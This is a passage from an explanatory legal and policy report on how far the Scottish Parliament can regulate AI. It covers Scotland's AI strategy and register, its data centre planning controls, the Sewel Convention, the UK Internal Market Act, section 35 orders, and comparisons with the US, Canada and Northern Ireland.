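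Redrafting does not help much with the riskiest AI systems. The versions of the model-testing rule that would probably survive a legal challenge apply only to public bodies, so a company could ignore the rule and still offer its model to everyone else in Scotland.

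## What have the Scottish and UK governments done with their powers over AI?

Neither parliament has passed a general law on AI. The Scottish Government has relied on strategies and guidance, and since August 2026 also on planning controls over data centres. The UK Government has regulated AI through wider laws on data, online services, vehicles and products. Some of these laws needed Holyrood's consent.

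### Scotland's AI strategy

Scottish ministers published their current AI strategy in March 2026, a few weeks before the May election. It runs to 2031, with updates due in 2027 and 2029, and its stated purpose is responsible growth. The action plan covers eight "layers", including skills, data centres and semiconductors. Regulation is listed last, although ministers say the order does not reflect importance.

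The Scottish Government's boldest regulatory promise concerns Westminster's powers. By 2027 it intends to press for a UK approach that puts five principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, "on a statutory footing". The principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Scottish ministers accept that UK regulators already follow similar principles, but think that referring to them in legislation or guidance would make this more certain.

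The other promises, to review devolved safeguards and to report on Scottish AI rules, concern Scotland's own powers. Ministers also want the review to show closer alignment with the EU AI Act.

They give a commercial reason for following the EU, arguing that a company from a country with voluntary AI rules bears the heavier burden of proving that it complies when it sells into a country with statutory rules. This is only partly convincing, because a Scottish company that sells AI in the EU has to meet the EU's rules whatever the law is at home. A similar UK law would spare it some duplicated work, but it would not remove the EU checks unless the EU agreed to recognise British ones.

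The regulation plan contains no bill and no request for more powers. Its most practical idea is "sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies and regulators test changes to the rules. Elsewhere in the strategy, ministers promise a framework for the safe use of AI in health and social care by 2027, and an independent board to advise AI Scotland, the national programme that will deliver much of the plan. These measures concern services that Holyrood controls, so ministers could later turn them into law. For now they are policy, so a patient could not sue a health board for ignoring them.

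### The AI Register and the committee inquiry

The Scottish AI Register is a public list of AI systems that public bodies use. Lochhead (2026), then the minister for business, wrote to Holyrood's Economy and Fair Work Committee that use of the register "remains mandated for the public sector", and called it the best overview of where the government itself uses AI.

The mandate comes from ministers, since no Act of the Scottish Parliament requires public bodies to register their systems. It applies only to the public sector, so the register does not cover the banks, employers and shops whose systems affect people in Scotland. Even within the public sector, it lists only the systems that organisations enter. The Scottish Government seems to accept that there is more to do, because it has promised for 2027 to work with public bodies to make their use of AI more visible. Holyrood could probably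 create a statutory register, and could then decide what each entry must contain and what happens to a body that leaves a system out.

In January 2026 the committee's convener, Daniel Johnson, sent ministers the findings of its inquiry into AI and the Scottish economy. Most of its recommendations were about helping businesses and public services to adopt AI, including training for small firms, long-term funding and more computing teachers. But the committee also wanted an ethical framework that organisations would have to follow, and said they "should be required to demonstrate" how they had done so.

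Lochhead offered less than that. The government would produce an ethical framework for public bodies during 2026, and councils would have their own policies by 2028. Other sectors would be "encouraged" to treat the framework and the register as best practice. Holyrood's limited powers explain some of this caution, but not the lack of a statutory duty on public bodies, which Holyrood can regulate. A duty on every private company would conflict with the reservations on consumer protection, products and employment.

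When the committee raised copyright on behalf of artists, Lochhead replied that it was reserved and that ministers would work with the UK Government. The committee also asked ministers to address AI's environmental effects, though it had taken no evidence on them. Within six months, those effects had prompted the strongest action on AI that any Scottish government has taken.

### Data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and often water. The Scottish Government wanted more data centres. In the strategy, it celebrated an AI Growth Zone in Lanarkshire, backed by more than £8 billion of private investment, and promised to help investors bring forward further projects.

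Opposition to large data centres grew over the summer of 2026. According to the Scottish Greens' *Stop hyper-scale data centres in Scotland* (2026), developers had proposed 24 major sites that would together use up to 6,000 megawatts, more than one and a half times Scotland's current peak demand. That is an upper limit, because many of the proposals had not reached formal planning and some never will. The Greens also noted that the work on Scotland's last national planning update dated from 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT.

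Planning is devolved, and Scottish ministers could act without a new statute. In August they told planning authorities to notify them of every new data centre application within seven days of accepting it as valid. The Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026), announced on 16 September, required an environmental impact assessment for every new data centre with a capacity above 50 megawatts. Previously, planners decided case by case whether a project needed one, and they still do for smaller sites.

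On the same day, the Greens asked Holyrood to support a moratorium. Friends of the Earth Scotland's *Making sense of the Scottish Parliament vote on data centres* (2026) reports that every party proposed changes to the motion, and that the final version replaced the moratorium with a call for national planning guidance within a year and no decisions on applications until then. The SNP, Labour and the Liberal Democrats voted for it, the Conservatives and Reform voted against, and the Greens abstained. Hannah Mary Goodlad, the planning minister, said the guidance would appear by the end of 2026. The pause is temporary, as Business Quarter's *Scotland pauses hyperscale data centre decisions* (2026) notes.

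It was unclear whether the pause had any legal force, because a parliamentary motion does not bind a council deciding an application. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres* (2026), a letter to Goodlad from a coalition of more than 70 organisations, pointed out that an application in Larbert was due for a decision on 4 October. The pause appeared to depend on a voluntary agreement between the developer and the council. The coalition also noted that the new direction mentioned only new applications, although Goodlad had told Parliament that it also covered existing ones.

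Ministers resolved the first problem in December by using a stronger power. Quinn (2026), in *Scots Gov Moves to Limit Large-Scale Data Centres*, reports that they "called in" all five live applications for large data centres, so ministers will decide them instead of councils. Goodlad does not expect decisions until a consultation on a draft National Data Centre Framework ends on 8 June 2027 and longer-term guidance is in place.

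Under the draft, a data centre would have to run entirely on renewable and low-carbon energy, with no fossil fuels even for emergency backup. It would also need a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, meaning that cooling and other overheads add no more than 30% to the electricity its computers use. Developers would have to limit their use of water, build on previously developed land and find a use for waste heat. The draft sets no numerical cap, but Goodlad said she expected the measures to "significantly limit" the number of large sites. Ministers will also consult on a higher property tax for large premises, including data centres, and consider taking public stakes in projects.

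The framework is probably within devolved powers. Its purpose is to manage land, energy use and environmental damage, so its effect on internet services looks like a consequence of planning policy. The energy conditions are more likely to exceed those powers, because Schedule 5 reserves the generation and supply of electricity. A planning condition on one site is quite different from a rule about the electricity market, but a developer who lost a large investment because of a condition would have a reason to challenge it in court.

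These measures affect the AI industry more than anything in the strategy's chapter on regulation, and ministers introduced them in about four months. They do not regulate AI in the usual sense, since a data centre that meets every condition could train any model. The measures changed the government's position too. In March it was promoting data centres to investors. By December the land acquisition firm Advance was warning, in comments to the *Financial Times* that Quinn cites, that the delays could send investors a difficult signal.

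### The power to follow EU law

Scottish ministers have another power they could use on AI without a new Act. Before Brexit, Scottish legislation had to comply with EU law. In 2021 Holyrood gave ministers a "keeping pace" power to change devolved law by regulations so that it continues to match the EU's. McKay explains that ministers do not have to use this power, and that when they do, their purposes must include maintaining and advancing standards in areas such as the environment, equality and human rights.

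The power could bring parts of the EU AI Act into Scots law, but not the whole Act. Most of the EU's rules for companies that develop AI concern products or online services, which are largely reserved. The duties on public bodies that use AI are better candidates. For example, the Act requires public bodies to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before they start using them. Ministers could probably apply a similar duty to Scottish councils and health boards, as long as it covered only devolved functions.

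However, ministers cannot make these regulations after 29 March 2027 unless they extend the power, as the Act allows. The strategy's review of devolved safeguards is due by 2027, so without an extension the power could expire before or soon after ministers know which EU rules they want to copy.

Extending the power would limit Parliament's role, because MSPs can debate and amend a bill but can only accept or reject regulations. Regulations seem reasonable for applying a few technical duties, but a new set of rights against public bodies that use AI should probably go in a bill, which Holyrood could pass even without the power.

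### How Westminster asks for consent

The Sewel Convention would apply to any UK bill on AI that touched devolved matters. As McKay explains, it also covers bills that change the powers of the Scottish Parliament or Scottish ministers.

The Scottish Government normally sends Holyrood a memorandum within two weeks of a bill's introduction at Westminster, explaining what the bill does and which parts need consent. A committee examines the memorandum, and MSPs then vote on a motion to give or refuse consent to the relevant clauses. A motion can also give consent while criticising the bill. For example, one motion on the Welfare Reform Bill, introduced in 2011, consented to some clauses but urged the UK Government to reconsider the bill because it would harm vulnerable people.

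Before 2016, the Scottish Parliament consented to UK bills more than 140 times and refused once, when it approved only parts of a welfare bill. The UK Government then changed the bill. During that period the system worked largely by agreement between the two governments, which usually settled disputes before a vote.

Holyrood refused consent to the European Union (Withdrawal) Bill in May 2018, and Westminster passed it anyway, which it had never done before. It did the same with the Act that implemented the withdrawal agreement and the UK Internal Market Act, both in 2020, and with several later laws, including the Subsidy Control Act 2022. UK ministers argued that the word "normally" in the Sewel convention left room for exceptions and that Brexit was one. The argument was stronger for withdrawal itself than for the later laws, which dealt with more ordinary subjects such as subsidies and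 professional qualifications.

Holyrood could not challenge any of this in court. In the *Miller* case in 2017, the UK Supreme Court held that the Sewel convention is political and that judges have no role in policing it, even though it now appears in the Scotland Act.

Relations improved after Labour won the UK election in July 2024, and Holyrood did not refuse consent to any bill between then and the Scottish election of May 2026. This shows that the convention can still work, but it is no stronger than it was in 2018, and the improvement depends on which parties are in government and how they behave.

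The convention also covers only bills, which matters for AI because ministers often fill in the details of technology law later, through regulations. Holyrood has no formal role in examining regulations made at Westminster, even on devolved subjects. The Scottish Government only notifies it of them, usually within 28 days. McKay notes that UK ministers also have a continuing power to update laws inherited from the EU when technology changes. If a UK bill let ministers set standards for AI in schools, Holyrood could vote on that power while the bill was going through, but it could not vote on the standards unless the Act gave it that right.

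### Consent on the laws nearest to AI

Four recent UK Acts come closest to regulating AI. The Scottish Parliament's research service publishes a tracker, the Consent Lens, which records whether the two governments agreed on which clauses of each bill needed consent. The wording of the Acts indicates which parts are likely to be devolved, and in all four these are much smaller than the reserved parts.

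Internet services are reserved, so the Online Safety Act 2023 did not need Holyrood's approval for its main duties on social media companies and search engines, which also apply to some chatbots. But the Act also gives Scottish ministers a few powers, such as changing the list of Scottish child sexual abuse offences that companies must act against. New powers for Scottish ministers trigger the Sewel convention even when the wider subject is reserved.

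The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers the approval of self-driving vehicles and the rules on who is responsible for their driving, which fall within the road transport reservation. It also lets Scottish ministers grant permits in Scotland for automated services that resemble taxis, because taxi licensing is devolved. Section 50 lets the UK transport secretary change how existing traffic laws, some of which Holyrood made, apply to the person in charge of a self-driving vehicle. Devolved governments often worry about this kind of power because it could let a UK minister alter the effect of a Scottish Act.

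The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains new rules on automated decisions, which are reserved because they are data protection law. The Act also covers digital identity checks and allows public bodies to share information with the companies that carry them out. This affects Scottish authorities, including Revenue Scotland, the devolved tax body. The Act's sexual deepfake offence did not need the Scottish Parliament's consent because it does not apply in Scotland.

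The **Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025** lets ministers write new safety rules for products, including the software inside them. Product safety is mainly reserved, but ministers can also make rules to reduce a product's effect on the environment, which is largely a devolved subject. The Act mostly gives ministers powers to use later, so the gap over regulations matters more here than in the other three.

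The Scottish Parliament never refused consent between July 2024 and May 2026, so Westminster did not override it on either of the 2025 Acts. If the Scottish Parliament had disliked the UK's approach to AI, it could have withheld consent for Scottish taxi permits or identity checks, but the rules on vehicle safety, automated decisions and harmful content did not need its consent and would still have gone ahead.

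### A UK AI bill

Labour promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but had not done so by early December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and has indicated that such principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

The devolved governments have no guaranteed part in preparing a UK AI bill. They would be entitled to a request for consent if the bill dealt with devolved matters or changed their powers, but a law limited to safety tests for general-purpose models might do neither. Scottish ministers have weakened their own position by often saying that most AI regulation is reserved. If it is, most of the bill would not need Holyrood's consent.

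Scottish ministers can still try to persuade UK ministers, and the two governments have a formal structure for these discussions. *Intergovernmental activity update Q1 and Q2 2026* (Bosse, 2026) summarises meetings of eleven ministerial groups between January and June, on subjects including trade, transport, elections and business. None of the summaries mentions AI, which is surprising because the Scottish Government had recently promised to press for UK legislation. Officials may have discussed it privately.

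A UK AI bill could also let Scottish ministers decide how national standards apply in Scottish hospitals or schools. Westminster can give them powers on a reserved subject without changing Schedule 5, as it did when the Railways Act 2005 made them solely responsible for future ScotRail franchises. This would be quicker than amending the reserved list, but Westminster would set the terms of the power.

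### Power, capacity or will?

Lack of power explains part of Scotland's record. Holyrood probably could not regulate general-purpose models, consumer chatbots or hiring software in private firms, which are the uses of AI that many people worry about most. It would be unfair to blame Scottish ministers for not passing laws that a court would probably strike down.

The limits on Holyrood's powers do not explain the missing laws on public services. Holyrood could probably require public bodies to register and explain their automated decisions, and could probably limit police use of facial recognition, but it has done neither. Westminster's record also counts against this explanation, because it can legislate on every aspect of AI and has not passed a general AI law either.

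Lack of capacity is a more plausible reason, though the evidence is thinner. Scotland's recent programme to help small businesses adopt AI had a budget of £1 million. The business case for AI Scotland, including how to fund it, is not due until March 2027, and the committee acknowledged that the government's budget arrangements make it hard to plan over several years. Preparing an AI bill would require lawyers who understand both the technology and Schedule 5, and a mistake could lead to a Supreme Court case. But once data centres became urgent, the government found the staff to draft planning directions and a national framework for them within months.

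Political will therefore seems to be the main constraint, at least for devolved services. Ministers have a reasonable case for waiting, because Scottish companies sell mostly to the rest of the UK, a separate Scottish regime could add costs, and a UK law would cover far more of the risk. That case is much weaker for councils, hospitals and the police, which do not sell AI and already work under Scottish legislation.

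Data centres were different because they had local opponents. People in Larbert and Greenock could see what a developer wanted to build near them, councils faced deadlines, and the Greens could force a vote. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland pointed out that data centres had not featured in the parties' manifestos for the May election, yet by December they were subject to national controls. An algorithm that ranks benefit claims or hospital patients has no planning notice, and the people it affects may not know it exists.

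## Can UK law override or weaken a valid Scottish AI rule?

Yes, even an AI rule clearly within Holyrood's powers might have little effect. Under the UK Internal Market Act 2020, Scottish rules on what businesses may sell often do not bind sellers from the rest of the UK. Under section 35 of the Scotland Act, a UK minister can stop a valid bill from becoming law. Westminster can also change the limits on Holyrood's powers while a bill is waiting for Royal Assent, or pass its own law on the same subject, with only the Sewel Convention to discourage it.

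### The market access principles

While the UK was in the EU, EU law kept many rules on goods and services similar across the country. Brexit returned powers over these rules to the UK, including some on devolved subjects, and the UK Government wanted to prevent new trade barriers between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In December 2020, Westminster passed the *United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020*, which has two "market access principles", mutual recognition and non-discrimination.

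Under mutual recognition, if a business can lawfully sell goods in the part of the UK where it made or imported them, it can sell them in any other part without meeting the requirements there. This applies to rules on the goods themselves and on their labels, production, inspection and certification, but usually not to rules on how a shop sells them, such as where, when and to whom. However, if a sales rule is so strict that nobody could realistically comply, the Act treats it as a ban, and mutual recognition applies.

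The non-discrimination principle applies to those sales rules. A Scottish rule has no effect on incoming goods so far as it treats them worse because of where they come from. The same is true of a rule that looks neutral but puts incoming goods at a disadvantage, significantly harms competition and is not a reasonable way to protect health or public safety. An age limit that applied to every shop in Scotland would almost certainly comply with the principle.

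The principles are weaker for services. Mutual recognition covers only permission to operate, so a company authorised by a regulator in one part of the UK does not need a second authorisation elsewhere. Other conditions on doing business still apply to incoming companies unless those conditions discriminate against them. The UK Government (2025) overstated the Act's effect when it wrote, in its response to a review, that a service provider need only comply with the regulations where it is based.

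A Scottish rule that conflicts with either market access principle remains law. Brown Swan (2026), in *The UK Internal Market Act 2020 and implications for the Scottish Parliament*, explains that the Act "disapplies" the rule to goods and services from other parts of the UK, but the rule still binds goods made in or first imported into Scotland and providers regulated there. By contrast, a provision outside legislative competence is void for everyone. Holyrood can therefore pass a rule that many sellers may legally ignore, but it cannot exempt the rule from the Act, because Schedule 4 to the Scotland Act 1998 protects the Act from modification.

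### An AI companion from Leeds, Glasgow and California

Suppose Holyrood tried to protect children's mental health by banning the sale of AI companions unless an independent auditor had checked them and a label gave the result. A court might well strike down this rule under the reservations on product labelling and internet services, but assume it survived. It would cover both a talking toy with a built-in AI model and a phone app that does the same job.

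Section 16 of the *United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020* defines goods as tangible, movable things. The toy fits this definition, but a downloaded app or a website chatbot does not, so only the Act's rules on services could apply to it.

| Seller | Talking toy | Phone app |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Exempt | Must comply, unless the rule discriminates |
| Glasgow | Must comply | Must comply |
| California | Depends on where the toy enters the UK | Must comply; protection from discrimination only with a UK base |

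England has no similar rule, so a toy made in Leeds could go on sale in Edinburgh without an audit or a label, while one made in Glasgow would need both. The Glasgow company could not avoid the rule by sending finished toys to Leeds and back, or by packing them there. It might avoid the rule by moving a major stage of manufacturing to England, because under the Act, where a toy counts as made depends on where the last significant regulated production step took place.

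The Californian toy would be exempt if it arrived by ship at an English port, but not if it arrived by plane at Glasgow Airport. Foreign manufacturers could easily take advantage of this, and many would get the exemption without trying, because most UK container traffic already arrives through English ports.

The Act would protect the app much less. An audit requirement that applied equally to every provider would bind the Leeds company as well as the Glasgow one. The Californian company would also have to comply, and if it had no permanent establishment in the UK, it could not rely on the Act's protection against discrimination. Enforcing the rule against it would be difficult, as it would be for any national regulator.

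The result could change if Holyrood required a licence from a Scottish regulator instead of an audit. At first the licence would probably bind the Leeds company, which would have no English authorisation for Scotland to recognise. But if Westminster later created an English licence with lighter conditions, the company could probably rely on that one in Scotland, which would weaken the Scottish licence.

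The Internal Market Act does not cover some duties on service companies, including duties to notify or register with a regulator and duties that also apply to people who do not provide services. Holyrood could therefore require everyone who uses an AI system for a certain purpose to keep records, whether they are a software company, a farmer or a charity. A rule aimed at online services also avoids the mutual recognition principle for goods, but it is more likely to fall within the reservation of internet services, so drafting a rule to avoid the Act can make a competence challenge more likely to succeed.

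### Public services, transport and qualifications

The *United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020* allows exclusions from its market access principles. According to Brown Swan, neither principle currently applies to healthcare, social services or transport services. Scottish rules on how private clinics use AI, how care companies monitor their clients or how a robotaxi operator gets a licence should therefore bind English companies too. As originally enacted, Schedule 2 of the Act also excluded from mutual recognition services provided by public bodies, or on their behalf in connection with public functions. That would probably cover a contractor that assessed benefit claims for a council.

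A software company that sells a diagnostic tool to a hospital is a harder case, because it may not be providing healthcare itself. But this matters little if the hospital must test the tool, because that duty does not ban any sale, so there is nothing for the Act to disapply.

The exclusions for goods are much narrower. The health exclusions, for example, cover pests, diseases and public health emergencies that pose an "extraordinary threat", so they would not cover a badly designed toy. UK ministers can change the lists by regulations. They must ask the devolved governments for consent, but can go ahead without it after a month. In 2023 they made regulations on services without the consent of Scottish ministers, who had objected that the changes would bring financial services and electronic communications within the Act's scope.

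A separate part of the Act covers professional qualifications, and it has already affected a Scottish bill. SPICe Spotlight's *The UK Internal Market Act 2020 and the Non-surgical Procedures and Functions* (2026) describes a bill on cosmetic procedures, which the Scottish Government introduced in October 2025. The government wanted to set training standards for practitioners, but under the Act's automatic recognition rules, someone who lawfully did this work in England without those qualifications could still do it in Scotland. Ministers therefore added a power to create an individual assessment process, which the Act accepts as an alternative to automatic recognition. Jenni Minto, the public health minister, called the solution "cumbersome".

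Holyrood could face the same problem if it required AI auditors to hold a Scottish qualification. Auditors already working in England might not need it, unless Scotland offered to assess their skills individually. This automatic recognition applies only when the restricted task is essential to a profession in a significant number of cases, so the outcome would depend partly on whether AI auditing had become a separate profession.

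### The deposit return dispute

The Act's best-known effect on Scottish policy was on a planned deposit return scheme for bottles and cans. Shoppers in Scotland would have paid a small deposit on each drinks container and got it back when they returned it. Holyrood approved the regulations in May 2020, four months before the Internal Market Bill reached Westminster. However, the Act protects older rules only if they already applied to sales just before it took effect, and the scheme had not started. Without an exclusion, drinks made in England could have been sold in Scotland without the deposit.

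The governments disagreed about whether Scotland had asked for its deposit return scheme to be excluded from the UK Internal Market Act. The Scottish Government said it had raised the issue in July 2021 as part of a broad request on waste policy, but its published timeline shows that officials did not begin assessing the deposit scheme separately until October 2022. In February 2023 Alister Jack, the UK Government's Scottish Secretary, suggested in the Commons that Scotland had made no request. At a meeting less than two weeks later, UK environment ministers acknowledged that Scottish ministers had "fully followed the agreed processes".

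On 27 May 2023 the UK Government agreed to a temporary exclusion that did not cover glass. On 7 June the Scottish Government delayed the scheme and blamed this decision. The scheme had other problems, and ministers had already postponed its launch that April after complaints from businesses. But the dispute left companies unsure what they would have to pay for, only months before the scheme was due to begin. Scotland now plans to join a wider scheme with England.

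Wales kept glass in its own scheme, and in February 2026 the UK Government offered it a conditional exclusion. The Welsh scheme must start on time, share a registration system with the rest of the UK and charge no deposit on glass until October 2031. Wales has therefore secured more of its policy than Scotland did, but UK ministers set the timetable.

Holyrood's other requests for exclusions also show how much depends on UK ministers. Scotland banned many single-use plastic items in June 2022, but the ban did not cover items made in or imported into the rest of the UK until the exclusion took effect ten weeks later. In March 2024 the Conservative government refused an exclusion for a Scottish ban on selling glue traps for rodents, arguing that a ban on using and possessing them would work nearly as well. The new Labour government agreed to the same exclusion that December, and it took effect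 in February 2026.

### The 2025 review

The Act required a review of the power to create exclusions, and the UK Government widened it to cover how the process worked, though it ruled out repeal. The outcome, published in July 2025, left the market access principles unchanged and set up three routes to an exclusion:

- **Common frameworks.** These are non-binding agreements between the UK's governments on how to manage policy differences, mainly in devolved areas that EU law used to cover. The UK Government will implement any exclusion that all four governments agree through a framework.
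- **Minimum economic impact.** The government that wants the exclusion must show that it would cost businesses no more than £10 million a year in direct costs. If the other governments accept the evidence, which they should assess within six weeks, the UK Government will make the exclusion. Once exclusions of this kind in one policy area reach a total of £50 million, later requests go to the relevant framework.
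- **Reserve process.** If no framework covers the subject, the cost is too high or the governments disagree, the relevant UK minister decides and should publish a response within six months.

Suppose that a Scottish AI audit cost each supplier £20,000 a year. If 400 suppliers from the rest of the UK needed one, the total would be £8 million, which is under the £10 million limit, and Scotland could use the quicker route. With 600 suppliers the total would be £12 million, and it could not. A rule on one kind of product would have a good chance of qualifying, but a rule on all business software would not.

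The common frameworks route suits AI less well because the EU had no general AI law when the UK left. A rule specifically about AI may not fall within any framework, and would then need one of the other two routes. The UK Government has promised to consider environmental protection and public health as well as economic effects, but its list does not mention privacy, fairness or protection from discrimination, which are among the most common reasons for regulating AI. Ministers could still consider these, but a Scottish request based on public health would fit the process better.

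The reforms improve on the old process, which had no deadlines and gave little explanation of how ministers reached their decisions. Horsley (2025), in *Reforming the UK Internal Market*, notes that the UK Government wants to manage future differences through common frameworks first, rather than through the Act. But the reforms are political promises, and SPICe Spotlight's *Outcomes of the UK Internal Market Act Review* (2025) points out that a future government could drop them. It also warns that the need for consensus could let one government deliberately delay a decision.

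MSPs may find it hard to follow these negotiations. Evidence in the Scottish Parliament committee report *Transparency of intergovernmental activity and its implications for parliamentary scrutiny* (2026), from which three members dissented, suggests that official summaries of ministerial meetings rarely reveal what anyone said. A committee examining a Scottish AI bill might not know whether its main rule would bind English suppliers.

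### Does the Act make Scottish rules pointless?

The UK Government's main argument is that the Act gives businesses certainty. A small company can sell across the UK without tracking four sets of product rules. The Government values trade between the four nations at £129 billion and considers it especially important to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Most of the 85 responses to its consultation opposed repeal or major reform, but more than half of all responses came from businesses and their representatives, so they do not reliably measure public opinion.

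The Scottish Government argues that the Act effectively prevents Holyrood from setting standards on devolved subjects, because products that meet English rules can enter the Scottish market anyway. For example, it says Scotland would have to accept gene-edited food from England even if Scottish law banned it. It also considers the Act stricter than the EU single market, where countries have more room to justify their own rules on grounds such as health. Angus Robertson, then Scotland's constitution secretary, said the Act in effect gives UK ministers a veto over devolved decisions, according to The Highland Times' *Angus Robertson Criticises UK Government Over Internal Market Act Review*. In February 2025 MSPs voted 73 to 47 to call for the Act's repeal.

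The best evidence on trade comes from a 2025 study of single-use plastics rules by the Office for the Internal Market, an advisory body within the UK's competition regulator. Based on interviews with businesses and trade associations, the study found that the rules had only "modest" overall effects on trade within the UK, although some businesses had suffered badly. Most companies that traded across the UK met the rules of every nation instead of making different products for each. Large companies knew about the market access principles but did not want to rely on them, partly because doing so could damage their reputations. Smaller companies knew much less about the principles.

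The study supports parts of both arguments. It suggests that different rules need not harm trade much, and that a Scottish rule can influence large companies even where the Act exempts them. But businesses strongly preferred the same rules everywhere, and the nations of Great Britain had introduced most of their plastics bans at similar times. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if Scotland kept a strict rule for years and England did not.

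AI may differ from plastics because a company that has audited its model for Scotland does not need to repeat the work for each English customer. A large developer might therefore find it simplest to comply everywhere. A small Leeds company with three Scottish customers would be more likely to rely on the Act, or to stop selling in Scotland if the Act did not protect it.

The Scottish Government's argument seems right about goods. A Scottish rule on AI devices could burden manufacturers in Scotland but not their competitors elsewhere, which would give ministers a strong reason not to introduce it. The argument is much weaker for AI in general, because the Act has little or no effect on public services, policing and crime, where Holyrood has the most freedom to legislate.

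### Section 35 orders

Section 35 of the Scotland Act lets a UK minister stop a bill during the four weeks after Holyrood passes it. McKay explains that the minister can do this even when nobody doubts that the bill is within Holyrood's powers. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe either that the bill:

- would be incompatible with an international obligation, or with the interests of defence or national security; or
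- changes the law as it applies to reserved matters, and would have an adverse effect on how that law operates.

The UK Government has used this power once. In December 2022 Holyrood passed the Gender Recognition Reform (Scotland) Bill, which would have let people change their legal sex without a medical diagnosis and lowered the minimum age from 18 to 16. In January 2023 Alister Jack blocked it. He argued mainly that the bill would change who could hold a gender recognition certificate and so affect single-sex services, equal pay claims and other matters under the Equality Act 2010, which is reserved. He also objected to having two systems within the UK.

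The Scottish Government challenged the order in the Court of Session, arguing among other things that Jack had acted because he disagreed with the policy. Lady Haldane rejected the challenge in December 2023. She ruled that the bill changed the law as it applied to reserved matters and that Jack had reasonable grounds for his decision. She did not have to decide whether the bill was a good idea or whether she would have made the same decision. Scottish ministers did not appeal, and the bill has never become law.

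In April 2025, after the order was made, the Supreme Court held that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, even for someone with a gender recognition certificate. This weakens one of the main reasons for the order, but an order's validity depends on what the minister could reasonably believe when making it.

Section 35 is most likely to matter for AI when a bill makes a general change to Scots law. For example, a general rule making organisations responsible for the mistakes of their automated systems would change the law as it applies to reserved subjects such as financial services, so a UK minister could argue that it disrupted banking or insurance rules. The breadth that helps such a rule survive a court challenge can therefore also expose it to a section 35 order.

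The same applies to evidence. If Scottish courts could no longer presume that computers were reliable, prosecutors might find it harder to prove speeding from camera records. A minister could reasonably call that an adverse effect on road traffic law, which is reserved. Holyrood could reduce the risk by making an exception for approved devices.

Some AI bills could be vulnerable on the other ground, which applies even if a bill does not change reserved law. A UK minister might claim that strict limits on police facial recognition would harm national security, for example by delaying a search for a terrorist. An audit rule that made foreign companies hand over their source code might conflict with trade agreements such as the UK's with Japan, which restricts such demands but has exceptions for regulators. A minister would have very little basis for objecting to a rule that only required councils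 to publish a list of their AI systems.

Using regulations instead of a bill would not avoid the problem, because section 58 of the Scotland Act lets a UK minister revoke Scottish ministers' regulations on similar grounds. An EU-style AI duty introduced through the "keeping pace" power would therefore be open to the same objection.

The UK Government has used its section 35 power only once in more than 25 years, and the two governments' memorandum of understanding describes it as a last resort. The power can still influence decisions, because Scottish ministers may privately drop a proposal if they expect an order. Section 35 is probably a minor risk for most AI rules but a serious one for a general liability law.

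### Changing the limits while a bill waits

The Continuity Bill case shows how Westminster can change the result after Holyrood has voted. Holyrood passed the bill in March 2018 to keep EU law working in devolved areas after Brexit. In April the UK's law officers referred it to the Supreme Court. While the case was pending, Westminster passed the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 and added it to the statutes that Schedule 4 protects.

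In December the court decided that the bill as a whole did not relate to a reserved matter. The clause requiring Scottish ministers' consent to some UK regulations had been outside Holyrood's powers from the start. Many other provisions failed because the court applied the limits in force at the time of its judgment, and those provisions would have modified the newly protected Act. Scottish ministers abandoned the bill and later introduced a replacement, which created the keeping pace power.

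Westminster could do the same with AI. Suppose Holyrood passed a bill on AI in public services, the law officers referred it, and Westminster then passed a UK AI Act and put it on the protected list. Holyrood would still have power over schools and hospitals, but it could not pass a provision that implicitly disapplied any part of the UK Act. If that Act barred public bodies from adding to its requirements, the Scottish bill might lose most of its content. This would resemble pre-emption in the United States, where federal law displaces state law.

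Section 30(6) normally protects a Scottish Act that is already in force from later changes to the lists. Bills waiting for Royal Assent have no such protection, and a reference can extend the wait from about four weeks to many months, as it did in 2018.

The UK Government reasonably defends references on the ground that it is better to settle a doubt before a law takes effect than to strike the law down after people have relied on it. This is a good reason to let the court check a bill, but not to judge it by limits that did not exist when MSPs voted. For AI, the risk of such late changes is highest if both parliaments are legislating at once, since UK ministers could then change the protected list through a bill already before Westminster.

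## How do the United States, Canada and Northern Ireland divide power over AI?

In the United States, the states can regulate AI unless Congress overrides their laws. Canada's constitution lists federal and provincial powers separately, but both levels can often regulate the same subject for different purposes. Northern Ireland is part of the UK, like Scotland, but its devolution statute sorts subjects into three groups instead of Scotland's two, and some EU law still applies there.

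| System | Who holds a subject that no list names? | May both levels act? | What happens when they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | Holyrood | Yes on devolved matters, no on reserved ones | A Scottish provision on a reserved matter is not law; Westminster can override the rest |
| United States | The states, though Congress can usually reach it through its power over commerce | Yes, on most subjects | Valid federal law displaces state law |
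| Canada | Either level, depending on the subject's nature | Yes, if the subject has a federal and a provincial aspect | Federal law prevails as far as the conflict goes |
| Northern Ireland | The Assembly | Yes, though the Assembly needs UK consent on some subjects | Westminster can override the Assembly, and listed EU laws prevail over both |

### The United States

As in the Scottish design, the US Constitution lists the powers of Congress, and the Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people. But most of Congress's powers are not exclusive. Congress can regulate commerce between the states, which covers nearly every commercial AI product, and the states can regulate the same products until a federal law displaces theirs. A Scottish reservation bars Holyrood from a subject even if Westminster has never legislated on it. If the US Constitution had reserved internet services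 in that way, California could not have made rules for chatbots while Congress debated.

States can also apply their rules to sellers based elsewhere. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens, although almost all the pork sold there came from other states. A state may not discriminate against outside businesses, but it does not have to exempt goods that are lawful where they were made. The mutual recognition principle in the UK Internal Market Act requires Scotland to exempt such goods.

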